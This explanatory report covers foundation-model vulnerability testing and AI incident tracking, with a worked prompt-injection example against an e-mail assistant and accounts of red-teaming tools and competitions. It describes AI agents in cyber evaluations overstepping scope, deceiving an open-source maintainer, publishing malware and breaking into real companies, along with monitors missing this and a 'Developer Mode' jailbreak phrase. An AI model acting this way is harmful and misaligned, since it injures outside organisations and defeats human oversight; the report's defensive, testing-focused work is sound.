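# Finding Vulnerabilities in Foundation Models and Tracking AI Incidents Across Agencies

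## What counts as a model vulnerability and what counts as an AI incident

A foundation model, such as the language model behind a chatbot, is a large AI model that its maker trains on broad data and many others then adapt to their own purposes. Many products can depend on one model, so a fault in it may cause trouble in products its maker did not build. Testers search models for faults before they cause harm, while incident trackers record the harm that still happens so that companies and public agencies can learn from cases they did not see themselves.

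### The model, the product and the organisations involved

Almost everyone who uses a model does so through a product, which combines the model with standing instructions, filters, stored data and often tools. Tools are connections through which the model's output can start a web search, run code or send a message. A system that takes actions through tools is an agent. The developer is the company that builds the model, and the deployer is the company that uses it in a product or service. Wei and Heim (2025) observe in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* that most developers are currently also deployers, though they expect that intermediaries may begin to build services from several developers' models.

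The distinction matters when something goes wrong. "Claude" can refer to several model families and versions, used in different modes through a website, a programming interface or other companies' products, such as the code editor Cursor. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared twelve systems for reporting AI faults and consulted the people who receive the reports. Developers told them that to fix a fault, they need to know the model, its version, the access channel and the location, but most of the forms have a structured field only for the model's name. A user who complains that "the AI leaked my e-mail" may have encountered a fault in the model, a permission the deployer carelessly granted, or both.

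Four bodies recur in this work. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), evaluates models for security risks and makes voluntary testing agreements with developers. Its official NIST page is now titled *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, consistent with the executive order to rename AI "super intelligence" that Dinner (2026) describes in *'We are getting a lot of pressure from the administrator himself'*. Its research on agents appeared under the old name. The UK AI Security Institute is a British government body that tests advanced models, sometimes jointly with CAISI. The AI Incident Database accepts reports from anyone and has people review them; McGregor (2026) gave the running total in his title, *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports*. The OECD, an intergovernmental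 organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, which takes clusters of articles about the same event from a news intelligence platform, according to *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026).

### From hazard to harm

Longpre and colleagues define "hazard" and "vulnerability" identically, as a set of conditions that may lead to an incident, and note only that safety engineers favour "hazard" and security professionals favour "vulnerability". Wei and Heim, however, avoid using "vulnerability" for safety hazards because in cybersecurity the word implies an outsider who exploits the weakness, and an AI system can do damage without an attacker.

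The terms "hazard" and "vulnerability" can both be kept if they are defined differently. A hazard is any condition that could lead to harm under circumstances it has not yet met. A model's ability to write working malicious code is a hazard even if the developer wanted a model that good at programming. "Vulnerability" is a narrower term for a repeatable condition in a model, or in the system around it, that lets someone or something trigger behaviour the developer meant to prevent. The definition includes "something" because a badly formatted document can accidentally trigger the same failure as an attacker.

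Wei and Heim borrow from safety engineering a lifecycle with four stages:

- A *hazard* is a set of conditions or capabilities in a system that enables it to cause harm.
- A *situation* is a hazard in an environment where the harm could actually occur, such as a dangerous capability in a model that the public can use.
- A *near miss* is an event that could have caused harm and did not, generally because of some circumstance beyond the system's control. Their example is a political deepfake that an AI system produces and that social media platforms remove before it spreads.
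- A *harm event* is an event in which the system did cause harm.

Wei and Heim use "issues" for conditions (hazards and situations) and "incidents" for things that happen (near misses and harm events). Their study covers safety and rights and mostly omits attacks on AI systems, but these stages apply equally well to attacks.

In an invented example, a deployer sells small businesses an e-mail assistant that summarises the inbox and can forward messages. Before release, a tester sends it 200 ordinary-looking supplier queries, each with an instruction hidden in white text on a white background to forward the three latest invoices to an outside address. The assistant forwards the invoices in 6 of the 200 trials, or 3%. NIST calls this kind of attack agent hijacking, a type of indirect prompt injection in which the attacker plants malicious instructions in data that the agent is likely to take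 in. The attacker needs no access to the agent itself.

The tester has found a hazard, because the model acts on text that it should only summarise and the product lets the model send mail. Without the forwarding tool, the same weakness would usually produce nothing worse than a bad summary.

The deployer adds a filter for the tester's exact phrases and releases the product to 2,000 customers. Nothing has gone wrong yet, but any stranger can now write to the assistant, so the hazard has become a situation. A month later, an attacker words the hidden instruction differently and sends it to a bakery. The assistant tries to forward the invoices, but the bakery's mail server refuses because the outside address happens to be on a blocklist. This is a near miss, but nothing in the product prevented the leak.

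The attacker then switches to a new address and writes to 400 customers. The attack succeeds at the 3% rate the tester found, so the attacker gets the invoices of twelve customers, including the bakery. The attacker uses the bakery's invoices to send a convincing fake bill with new bank details to a hotel that buys bread from the bakery, and the hotel pays €38,000.

The bakery's owner finds the forwarded invoices in the sent folder and complains to the deployer. The deployer finds the hidden text in its logs and tells the developer. A local newspaper runs the story, and a reader submits it to the AI Incident Database. Each party knows a different part of what happened. The hotel knows the sum, the deployer knows what the assistant did and how many customers had it switched on, and the developer knows which other products use the same model. A newspaper article may well include the sum but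 none of the other details.

### Where an incident begins

McGregor, looking back to 2018, when the collection was a spreadsheet, explains that the word "incident" was chosen because it was broad. In McGregor's account, "accident" and "failure" exclude intentional harm, "vulnerability" and "hazard" do not name events, and "misuse" and "crash" are too specific. Organisations have since defined "incident" in different ways.

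*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares the main definitions of an AI incident. The AI Incident Database accepts an alleged "harm or near harm event" in which an AI system is implicated. The OECD requires that harm has followed, directly or indirectly, from the development, use or malfunction of an AI system. The qualifying harms are injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of rights, and harm to property, communities or the environment. The OECD calls anything that "could plausibly lead" to such an incident a hazard. In the e-mail assistant example, the blocked message could therefore count as an incident for the database but only as a hazard for the OECD.

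| Stage | The e-mail assistant | Wei and Heim | OECD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard | A tester gets 6 failures in 200 trials | Issue | Hazard |
| Situation | 2,000 customers have the product | Issue | Hazard |
| Near miss | A mail server blocks the forwarded invoices | Incident | Hazard |
| Harm event | Invoices leak and a hotel loses €38,000 | Incident | Incident |

The blocked message would count as an incident under the AI Incident Database's definition too, so anyone comparing its totals with the OECD monitor's should first remove the near misses. The broader definition is more useful for learning, because a near miss exposes the same weakness without harming anyone. Laws that require companies to report incidents tend to use narrower definitions.

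It can also be hard to decide how many incidents occurred. The attacker wrote to 400 customers and robbed twelve. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), which pools records from several databases, treats one harmful event or one continuous episode as one incident and includes any later lawsuits and fines in it. By that rule, the whole campaign is a single incident. The twelve businesses robbed might each count their loss as a separate incident, and Sidhu and colleagues list the question among their open problems.

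McGregor sorts incidents into accidents, misuse, and security incidents, in which the AI system is the target. The hijacking of the assistant is a security incident. It does not quite fit the pattern that *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) attributes to reporting in ordinary software security, where a malicious actor exploits a system and harms its operator, because the hotel had never used the assistant. Wei and Heim acknowledge that safety and security incidents often occur together, and suggest that they could be tracked in separate systems or routed differently within one.

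### How a model vulnerability differs from a software bug

Software security has decades of practice in finding faults, reporting them and distributing fixes, and much of that practice applies to AI systems. Some of the faults are also the same. NIST's *CAISI Issues Request for Information About Securing AI Agent Systems* notes that agents can have exploitable authentication or memory-management flaws like any other program, and a patch fixes these. Faults in the model itself differ in three respects.

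**Model vulnerabilities appear with some probability.** A language model usually picks its output partly at random, so the same hidden instruction may fail nine times and work on the tenth. Suppose each attempt on the e-mail assistant succeeds independently 3% of the time. A tester who tries ten times has a 74% chance of seeing no successful attack (0.97¹⁰ ≈ 0.74), while an attacker who tries a hundred times has a 95% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95). Ten trials without a successful attack are therefore weak evidence of safety. Conventional programs have intermittent bugs too, but an engineer who finds the cause can normally say what conditions trigger the bug. For a model, the success rate is often the best description available, and a small change of wording can shift it.

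**A model vulnerability often can't be fixed by patching a single line of code.** SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a web form and the database runs them, resembles the e-mail attack because in both the system treats data as instructions. But developers can prevent SQL injection with parameterised queries, which stop the database engine from ever interpreting the form's contents as a command. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues that language models have no place for such a barrier. The model receives the deployer's instructions and the stranger's e-mail as one run of text, and it predicts the next token (a word or part of one) from all of it. Developers can lower the attack's success rate by training the model to prioritise genuine instructions or by marking untrusted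 passages. Filters for known phrases do little, since an attacker can always rephrase.

He concludes that prompt injection may never have a complete fix like the one for SQL injection. This is an expert's judgement about present models, not a proof, but either way the practical advice is to limit what a hijacked model can do. While the e-mail assistant is processing a stranger's message, it should have no more power than the deployer would give that stranger, so it should not be able to forward invoices. A company can still close a particular route of attack, as Microsoft did with EchoLeak, a real case similar to the invented one. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) records no known exploitation of customers.

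**Many models and products may share a vulnerability.** The best evidence comes from a public competition in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack agents running on 13 leading models. NIST's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* states that attacks succeeded against every model at least once. When later tests replayed the successful attacks elsewhere, certain families of attack worked across models and scenarios, possibly because the models share a weakness in how they follow instructions. Attacks that had beaten the more robust models were especially likely to work on the less robust ones, but the reverse did not hold.

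The result shows that all 13 models can be hijacked. It provides little evidence of how often customers will encounter hijacking, because the participants were trying hard and chose their own methods. The number of successful attacks differed sharply between models, and the more capable models were not always safer.

Ordinary software products also share faults when thousands of them include the same library, but the library has a name and version number that each product's owner can look up. An attack that works on models from five developers has no such identifier. Longpre and colleagues found that organisations that receive reports do not pass them on by default, so whoever discovers a shared flaw has to write to every affected company separately.

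### Why the field needs both tests and incident records

Testers can only look for problems that somebody has thought of. The e-mail tester wrote messages that a thief would write, so she did not try a harmless newsletter whose footer says "forward this to all your contacts". Sidhu and colleagues point out that assessments before release check for anticipated failures under controlled conditions, while real use adds attacks, purposes and behaviours that nobody planned for. Wei and Heim's list of recent cases includes an AI system that accidentally deleted all of a company's code, with no attacker involved. Passing an earlier round of tests also offers limited reassurance, and NIST advises that evaluations of agent hijacking must keep adapting as systems change.

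Incident records have the opposite limitation, because they omit conditions that have not yet harmed or nearly harmed anyone. According to Wei and Heim, only methods such as red teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system fail) and model evaluations can reveal these conditions. Waiting for the first record is unacceptable when the harm is rare and very severe.

Near misses fall between vulnerabilities and incidents. In one hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, 82% of reported safety incidents did no harm and fewer than 1% did major harm, so a tracker that accepted only major harm would have excluded more than 99% of the reports. It is unknown whether AI incidents follow similar proportions. Sidhu and colleagues find no widely adopted system for collecting AI near misses, although several older high-risk industries have one.

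Automatic monitoring does not replace human reports either. In an analysis of generative AI cloud services that Sidhu and colleagues cite, humans rather than automated monitors reported 38.3% of production incidents. Those incidents were faults in a provider's own service, where the logs were at hand. Harm further downstream is harder to see, and people who notice it may not trace it to an AI system. If the bakery's owner had never opened the sent folder, the hotel's €38,000 would have been recorded as ordinary invoice fraud.

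## Planning a vulnerability test: threat, access, testers and containment

Before she sent her first message, the tester who got the e-mail assistant to forward invoices had decided whom to imitate (a stranger with an e-mail account), what to attack (the finished product, including its forwarding tool), who would do the work (herself) and where the forwarded invoices would end up. A planner who skips one of these four decisions still gets a number, but it may mean very little. In the summer of 2026, several organisations also found out that a badly contained test can itself cause an incident.

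### The threat model

A threat model describes who might cause a failure, what access and skill they have, and what harm would follow. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, treats it as the core of a red-teaming exercise because it determines which tests are fair and which replies count as harmful. Each of CSET's worked examples lists the AI system, its privileges, the people involved, the vulnerability, the downstream effects and a possible defence.

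Suppose the company selling the e-mail assistant had worried about dishonest customers rather than strangers. Its testers sign in as customers and type 500 requests for another customer's mail into the chat window. All 500 fail, because each customer's assistant can open only that customer's mailbox. The result is correct and repeatable. But at the 3% success rate from the earlier example, 500 e-mails with hidden instructions would have produced about 15 leaks. Managers who read "0 failures in 500 attempts" before the release can't tell from it that the testers never tried such e-mails.

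| Entry | Threat model that misses the fault | Threat model that finds it |
|---|---|---|
| Privileges | Reads one mailbox | Reads one mailbox and forwards messages |
| People | A customer typing in the chat window | A stranger who can only send e-mail |
| Vulnerability | Revealing another customer's mail | Obeying instructions inside an incoming message |
| Downstream effects | Loss of privacy between customers | Stolen invoices, then fraud against the customers' clients |
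| Possible defence | Separate mailboxes | No forwarding while the assistant handles a stranger's message |

The mistake is visible in the privileges entry. A planner who lists every tool the product can use, and asks who can put text in front of the model while each tool is available, will usually think of the stranger's e-mail fairly quickly.

Some threat models have no attacker. In CSET's other example, a chatbot gives false legal advice to someone without legal training, who relies on it in court and gets fined. Testers for that case should write as worried laypeople would, and someone with legal knowledge has to check the answers. CSET also warns against applying a result from one threat model to another. A tool that tricks an office assistant into e-mailing secrets is a poor measure of the risk that the same assistant will destroy company infrastructure unprompted, because the people,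 the harm and the consequences differ.

Threat models also go out of date. In *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, calls for regular updates as new methods of attack appear and the balance between attackers and defenders shifts. Planners of cybersecurity tests now also have to list the agent they are testing as an actor in the threat model.

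### The target and the level of access

The planner next has to choose whether to test the bare model or the finished product. Testing the bare model can reveal weaknesses that every product built on it might inherit, while testing the product shows whether its filters and permissions keep those weaknesses from causing harm.

A clean result can mislead whether the test covers the model alone or the whole product. A model that ignores hidden instructions in a short laboratory prompt may follow them once a deployer adds pages of standing instructions and a forwarding tool. A product may pass only because its filter blocks the tester's phrases, leaving a fault in the model that could affect the next product. A developer needs to test both the model and the product. A deployer who can run only one test should test the product, since customers use it and the deployer can change it.

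Testers must also decide whether to leave the safeguards on. Developers and government evaluators often switch off the classifiers (separate filters that block dangerous requests) to measure what the model could do if somebody got past them. The result overstates what an ordinary customer could get from the released product.

*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) divides access to the model into three broad levels. With black-box access, testers send inputs and read outputs. They can establish that a failure happens and how often, and they work under much the same conditions as most attackers. They cannot see how close a harmless reply came to being harmful.

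Grey-box access also lets testers see some of the model's internal numbers, such as logits, the raw scores from which the model picks its next token, or activations, the intermediate values it computes. Suppose the e-mail assistant does not follow the hidden instruction in any of ten trials, but each time the scores imply a 3% chance of the token that opens a forwarding command. A tester who can read the scores would find this fault, while one with only query access would probably report nothing after the ten trials.

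White-box access gives testers the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), architecture and training data, along with the developer's documentation. Testers need it to look for faults that ordinary inputs have not yet exposed, such as a trigger someone planted during training.

External testers usually get the least access. According to *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box* (2025), most external assessments examine only inputs and outputs, so they can miss how a model produces its replies and where it is weak. Developers have reasons to be careful about granting more access, because the weights are among their most valuable assets. Hurel and colleagues list seven security risks of outside access, including model theft, accidental exposure and stolen login details. They recommend familiar precautions, such as giving evaluators only the privileges they need, for a limited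 time.

It makes sense, then, to ask for the shallowest access that can answer the question in the threat model. For the stranger's e-mail, the tester needs to query the full product and read its tool-call log. Without the log, she would miss every case where the assistant tried to forward the invoices and the mail server rejected the message.

### The testers

In-house experts know the system, can see its internals and can start immediately. But they share the assumptions of the people who built it, and Hurel and colleagues suspect that fast development and commercial pressure leave even well-intentioned developers with blind spots. Outside specialists bring their own methods. METR studies how much of a substantial task an AI system can carry out, and Irregular builds cybersecurity tests. But time is often short. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* gives a typical turnaround of 48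 to 72 hours for work involving at least thousands of simulated runs.

Government evaluators can sometimes get access that a private firm cannot. For example, developers let the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) test models with classifiers turned off. AISI assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025, according to Hurel and colleagues. Government evaluators suit threat models that involve national security, but a small deployer can't simply hire them.

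Public competitions and bounties attract testers whom planners would not have thought to recruit. A competition runs for a fixed period and ranks its entrants, while a bounty pays for any finding that meets its terms. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition in which entrants submitted 1.8 million attacks on 22 agents in 44 scenarios, about seven times as many attempts as in the agent-hijacking competition that NIST described. More than 60,000 of the attacks, or about 3%, made an agent break its rules. One entrant can use the same trick hundreds of times, so this figure counts successful attempts, not separate faults.

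Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a smaller exercise with a narrower question. For a week in February 2025, the company put a Claude model with new filters online and challenged the public to get it to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. The 339 participants held more than 300,000 chats and spent an estimated 3,700 hours on them. Four people got answers to all eight questions, one of them with a single method that worked on every question. Anthropic paid the four a total of $55,000, or about $15 per hour spent by all participants, excluding its own staff costs.

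A large competition is good for finding many different attacks, while the Anthropic exercise gives some idea of how much work it takes to defeat one defence.

Human testers still find problems that programs miss. CSET surveyed 23 red-teaming resources, and most of those that can run tests send prepared prompts in a fixed sequence. A person can notice a weak refusal and change the next question. Some tools now use one AI system to attack another, which is fast and cheap, but CSET doubts that such systems are creative enough for good red teaming. Subject knowledge also matters, because a lawyer will spot an invented precedent that a general-purpose scoring program may accept.

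For the e-mail assistant, it would be sensible to start with a few days of fully logged in-house testing and then offer a modest bounty for testing a copy of the product filled with invented customers. This order makes it less likely that the bounty will go towards paying outsiders for flaws the staff could have quickly found themselves.

### Containing the test

Containment is a particular problem when testing cybersecurity skills. Real attackers use the internet, so a test without it may not represent a realistic risk, as *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) points out. But an agent that has internet access and is told to break into a system can also break into systems outside the test.

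AISI deliberately accepted that risk in the tests described in its *Incident Report* (2026). The report covers 122 runs in which seven models worked on two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where an agent has to find a protected piece of data. The agents had open internet access so that they could download tools, and AISI had switched off the developers' classifiers. In 10 of the runs, between 25 and 28 July 2026, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the most serious case, an agent submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and used fake identities to press a maintainer to approve it, but the maintainer refused. AISI has found no resulting harm, but it concedes that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided and that avoiding it depended on human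 vigilance.

Nine of the 43 Mythos 5 runs and one of the 35 Sol runs included these actions, and both of Sol's actions came from the same run. The runs were not independent, so these proportions (21% and 3%) are not reliable failure rates. Most of the actions belonged to one sustained effort by a single agent, and agents left accounts and instructions on the code-sharing site GitHub that later agents found and used. OpenAI (2026) adds that Sol reused an access token that another company's agent had left in public.

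AISI names several causes. The agents' internet access was unrestricted. The institute had no dedicated real-time monitoring of the evaluation, so staff were alerted only when its general security monitoring detected unusual traffic leaving a test machine. They then stopped every run within an hour. Some prompts also contained an error that made the task look impossible by the intended route, but that can't be the whole explanation, since some agents misbehaved even when they had what they needed to solve the task.

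AISI also says it never told the agents to stay off the open internet or to avoid deceiving people. But according to OpenAI, the prompt identified the networks in scope and named several systems as out of scope. Written limits that left internet use open did not restrain these agents.

The other cases came from tests that Irregular built, where the internet access was a mistake. After OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test and into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own evaluation runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes six runs in which Claude models gained access to three organisations' real systems. The prompts had described a simulation with no internet connection, but the machines were online because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular.

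The three organisations came to harm in different ways:

- In four runs, Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching its fictional target and attacked a real company whose web domain had the same name. It got into a database with several hundred rows of live data.
- Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public registry. In the hour or so before the registry removed it, 15 real systems downloaded and ran it, and the model used one security company's credentials to get further into that company's infrastructure.
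- An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when its reasoning reached the conclusion that the target was real.

Anthropic managed to reach two of the three organisations before it published, and neither had noticed anything.

Other developers had used the same tests. OpenAI says one of its models also exploited the real website with the fictional company's name. Meta confirmed its own case to Fortune (2026), and The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes the same confusion between a fictitious company and a real one. In September, Google acknowledged that its Gemini model had got into three companies' systems in May, according to The Business Times' *Google joins OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta in disclosing AI hacks*. Gemini guessed a password at the company with the shared name. It got into the other two using credentials it found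 in public repositories while searching the web for that name. Google says the model stopped in all three cases.

Irregular traces the problem to a single test scenario. Its engineers normally check invented names against real companies, but this time they missed a little-known domain. This explains only part of what happened, because Anthropic's three incidents each involved a different scenario and had the open connection as their common fault. The Record quotes a critic, Woodward, who objects that the company gives no dates, no named owners for its corrective measures and no criteria for checking them: "Nothing in the post is falsifiable by an outside reader."

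Anthropic's explanation has changed too. In July it called the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models, since the models' written reasoning mostly treated the real systems as part of the exercise. In a later assessment, Anthropic (2026) reports a fourth incident, from January 2026, which its first search had missed, and says it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed from what Claude wrote. Its staff had restarted Mythos 5 from points within the original run and added signs that the internet was real. The model largely carried on until the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now attributes the incidents partly to biased reasoning and recklessness. Google, by contrast, does not regard Gemini's behaviour as misalignment, according to Eastern Eye's *How did Google’s Gemini end up hacking three real companies?*

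A planner does not need to settle that disagreement, because cutting the test machines off from the internet works whether the agent is confused or reckless. Anthropic still thinks none of its four incidents would have occurred if its test machines had been cut off as intended.

Such events are also easy to overlook afterwards. Irregular estimates that they occur in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually hundreds of steps into a run. Someone who read 1,000 of Anthropic's 141,006 runs at random would have about a 96% chance of missing all six bad ones. Automated monitors can read every run, but they also make mistakes. Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning after the event. These would have missed the malicious package, because the reasoning led them to classify the environment as a simulation. Anthropic's live blocking monitors caught such behaviour reliably.

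These cases suggest a checklist for any test in which an agent can run code or send messages:

1. Block outgoing connections by default and allow only the destinations the task needs. Before each batch of runs, try to reach the internet from inside the test machine.
2. Have the developer and the tester sign one description of the set-up, covering internet access, safeguards, credentials and scope. Anthropic and Irregular had different understandings of the first item.
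3. Check every invented company, domain and software package against real ones before each run, because new names appear constantly. Domains ending in ".test" are safer, since nobody can register them publicly.
4. Solve the task by the intended route before giving it to an agent, and give the agent an approved way to stop. In Anthropic's fourth incident, the model broke into outside systems after it had failed to abort its task.
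5. Tell the agent truthfully whether it has internet access and which systems it may touch. Do not count this as containment.
6. Watch network traffic during the run, and give somebody the authority to cut the connection without asking first.
7. Remove accounts, tokens and files after every run so that the next agent cannot pick them up.
8. Search every transcript afterwards and have people read the suspicious ones. NIST recommends transcript review anyway, because it also exposes agents that cheat and tools that do not work.
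9. Decide in advance who will contact affected outsiders, and who may see the transcripts.

For the e-mail assistant, most of this takes an afternoon. The tester fills the mailbox with invented invoices and sets the mail server to deliver only to an address she controls. If she had used real invoices and an ordinary mail server, each of her six successful trials would have leaked real data.

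## Running scanners and automated attackers

The e-mail tester could read 200 results herself, but she needs software if she has to check for twenty kinds of failure and repeat the checks whenever the developer updates the model. A scanner sends a library of test inputs to a model and scores the replies. An automated attacker runs the same basic loop but also writes new inputs, usually with the help of another language model.

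### The search loop

```
behaviour = one thing the system must not do
input     = first test input
queries   = 0

while queries < budget:
    reset the system to its starting state
    result  = send input; record the reply and every tool call
    queries = queries + 1
    verdict = judge(result, behaviour)
    save input, result, verdict and system version
    input   = next input
```

A scanner with a fixed library tries the next input on its list, while an automated attacker either revises the most promising input so far or drops it and tries another idea.

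For the e-mail assistant, "calls the forwarding tool with an address the customer did not supply" is a better behaviour to test than "leaks data", which is too vague. A few lines of code can check the tool-call log for such calls. Resetting between trials stops notes or sent mail from one trial affecting the next.

Free text is harder to judge. CSET found that more than half of the evaluation tools it surveyed used AI scorers, but it found no information in the documentation about how reliable the scores were. Someone therefore has to check a sample of the scores against the replies.

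An automated attacker also needs feedback more detailed than a run of "no", such as a score from 1 to 10 that shows which revision helped. A real attacker may get less feedback, since the stranger in the example can't see the bakery's screen. But he could subscribe to the assistant and practise on his own inbox, so it's reasonable to give the test program this feedback.

A team can stop a scan at the first successful attack if it only wants to know whether a fault exists. If it wants a failure rate, it has to run the whole planned scan, because stopping at the first success tends to overstate the rate.

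| Type of tool | What the tester supplies | What comes out | Access | Main cost | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed library | A target and a selection of tests | Pass rates and a log of failures | Queries | Queries to the target | New attacks |
| Programmable framework | Goals, attack methods and scoring rules | Logs and scores | Queries to a model or a whole product | Staff time | Anything the team did not set up |
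| Attacker that revises its attempts | A goal, an attacker model and a judge | Successful inputs and the steps that led to them | Queries with visible replies | Several model calls per attempt | Faults that early attempts give no hint of |
| Attacker trained by reinforcement learning | Goals, a reward and a target to practise on | A reusable attacker model | A very large number of queries | Training | Other attacks, once one trick earns the reward |
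| Auditing agent | Short descriptions of scenarios | Scored transcripts | Queries, usually with control of the target's instructions and tools | Long conversations between models | Behaviour that appears only when the model detects no test |

### Fixed libraries

The best-known open scanner is garak. Derczynski, Galinkin and colleagues (2024) modelled it on Nmap, which maps a computer network by sending packets and analysing the responses. A *probe* sends prompts, sometimes thousands, aimed at one kind of weakness, and a *detector* scores the replies. Optional *buffs* alter the prompts, for instance by paraphrasing or encoding them. The target can be anything that takes an input and returns text, so garak can scan a finished chatbot as well as a bare model.

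One of its probes asks for program code, and the detector checks whether the software packages named in the reply exist. An invented name is dangerous because an attacker can register it for a malware package and wait for programmers to install it. The detector for a famous family of jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to break its rules) instead looks for phrases such as "Developer Mode". It will miss a model that obeys without using such a phrase, and may flag one that quotes the phrase while refusing.

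According to *garak, LLM vulnerability scanner*, NVIDIA's package page for version 0.15.0, the program runs every probe by default and collects ten replies to each prompt. It prints the number of acceptable replies beside the total, writes every attempt to a report file, and lists the failures in a separate log. The software is free, but the user may have to pay for the queries.

Derczynski and colleagues acknowledge that garak does not address faults in the wider system, such as weak access controls. A clean scan of the e-mail assistant's model would therefore not show that the invoices are safe. They also reject its use as a benchmark, because settings can differ between runs and what counts as a failure depends on the deployer's policy. CSET nevertheless groups garak with benchmark-style tools because they rely on fixed sets of prompts. NVIDIA describes a mixture of static and adaptive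 probes, but most of the listed probes do appear to use fixed prompts.

In March 2026, Mozilla's security project 0DIN released a scanner built on garak, under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence. *The AI security community needs better tools. Here's ours* says the scanner adds a graphical interface, scheduled scans and reports. Every probe in 0DIN's own library began as a finding a researcher submitted for a bounty, so the tests should be closer to what attackers try. But 0DIN promises to release its exclusive probes as open source only "periodically", and it offers tests for undisclosed attacks through its managed service, so users of the free version may not have the newest tests.

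### Programmable frameworks

Microsoft's *PyRIT* leaves more of the design to the tester, who chooses the target, the attack method, the scorer and any converters, which rewrite an input before PyRIT sends it. A test may simply apply one converter and send the result, or it may use half a dozen AI models to write and refine an attack over several turns. The package page lists version 1.2.1, which has a command-line scanner, a browser interface and a Python framework. PyRIT can also operate a web browser, so a team can test the finished product through the page its customers use.

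*Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), by Microsoft's own red team, credits PyRIT with a major shift from fully manual to automation-assisted probing. PyRIT is also becoming less distinct from fixed libraries. Version 1.0.0, released in July 2026, adopted several techniques from garak, according to *PyRIT Assess*, a review by the consultancy Rubinlake.

Promptfoo works from a configuration file, and its *How to Red Team Foundation Models* shows the three main entries: a purpose, which describes the application; plugins, which generate inputs for particular weaknesses; and strategies, which determine how those inputs reach the target. The user gets each prompt and response, with the reason for the pass or fail. In March 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced an agreement to buy Promptfoo, subject to the usual closing conditions, and said that work on the open-source project would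 continue. Anyone who uses Promptfoo to compare OpenAI's models with a competitor's should keep the transcripts and check some verdicts with a second judge.

All of these tools require the operator to configure the test. *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (2026) describes a product from the security company Dreadnode in which an agent takes a goal in plain language and designs the test itself. This may well save time, but the tester still has to compare the plan with her threat model. An agent told to "check for data leaks" could easily use its whole budget testing the chat window.

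### Attackers that revise or learn

NVISO's *An introduction to automated LLM red teaming* describes the usual setup, in which one language model writes an attack, the target model replies, and a third model, the grader, decides whether the attack worked. The attacker can then use the result in its next attempt. In Promptfoo's iterative strategy, which uses Tree of Attacks with Pruning, the attacker tries several revisions, discards the weak ones and builds on the rest. NVISO cites research in which the method needed an average of 16.2 tries to succeed against GPT-4o.

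Other automated attackers stay in one conversation and move gradually from harmless requests to the forbidden one. They can expose a model that refuses a direct request but complies after ten friendly messages. This method suits a threat model in which a dishonest customer chats with the assistant directly. It suits the stranger less well, unless the assistant answers his e-mails automatically.

A small model can serve as the attacker. Derczynski and colleagues trained GPT-2, which was already old and small, on conversations that had led other models to fail. Over twenty dialogues of five exchanges with each target, it drew toxic replies from all seven targets, at rates from 1.0% for GPT-3.5 to 26.7% for OPT 6.7B. These models are long out of date, and the experiment did not compare the attacker with a fixed set of prompts. NVIDIA still calls the tool a prototype, and it tests only for toxicity.

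An attacker that only revises its attempts starts from scratch in the next test. Reinforcement learning makes the improvement last by adjusting the attacker model's weights. The attacker writes an input, the target replies, and the judge's score becomes a reward. Training then makes inputs like the successful ones more likely. This can take many queries. For example, 500 rounds of training with 64 attempts each would use 32,000 queries before the actual test began. A team would therefore normally train the attacker against a model it runs itself, then check whether the attacks also work on the model it wants to test.

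*Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026) shows that a research group can assemble the components of an automated attacker from public sources. The software includes garak and VeRL, an open reinforcement learning library to which the researchers added reward functions. The models range from Qwen3-8B, with about 8 billion parameters, to one with about 234 billion.

A badly chosen reward can spoil the training of an automated attacker. If the judge counts a refusal as compliance because it repeats the forbidden request, training will produce an attacker that is good at getting such refusals. Rewarding only success also tends to make the attacker repeat one trick. Designers can add a reward for variety, but someone should still read a sample of the attacks before trusting a high score.

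### Auditing agents

Petri is for testers who do not yet know which failure to expect. Anthropic released it in October 2025 to look for tendencies such as deception, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and cooperation with harmful requests. The tester writes a short "seed" instruction that describes a situation. An auditor model then plays the users and simulates the tools, and a judge model scores the transcript. The auditor can go back to an earlier point in the conversation and try something different.

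A seed for the e-mail assistant might be that the customer has asked for a summary of unpaid bills and one supplier's message contradicts another. The auditor would invent the messages, watch what the assistant did and make the situation more difficult. The assistant could behave badly in such a test without being attacked, for instance by hiding a mistake or sending a payment reminder that nobody requested.

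Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) reports tests of 14 leading models with 111 seeds, which elicited deception and attempts to undermine oversight, among other behaviours. As with the hijacking competition, the results can't show how often customers will meet such behaviour, because the auditor deliberately steers models towards it.

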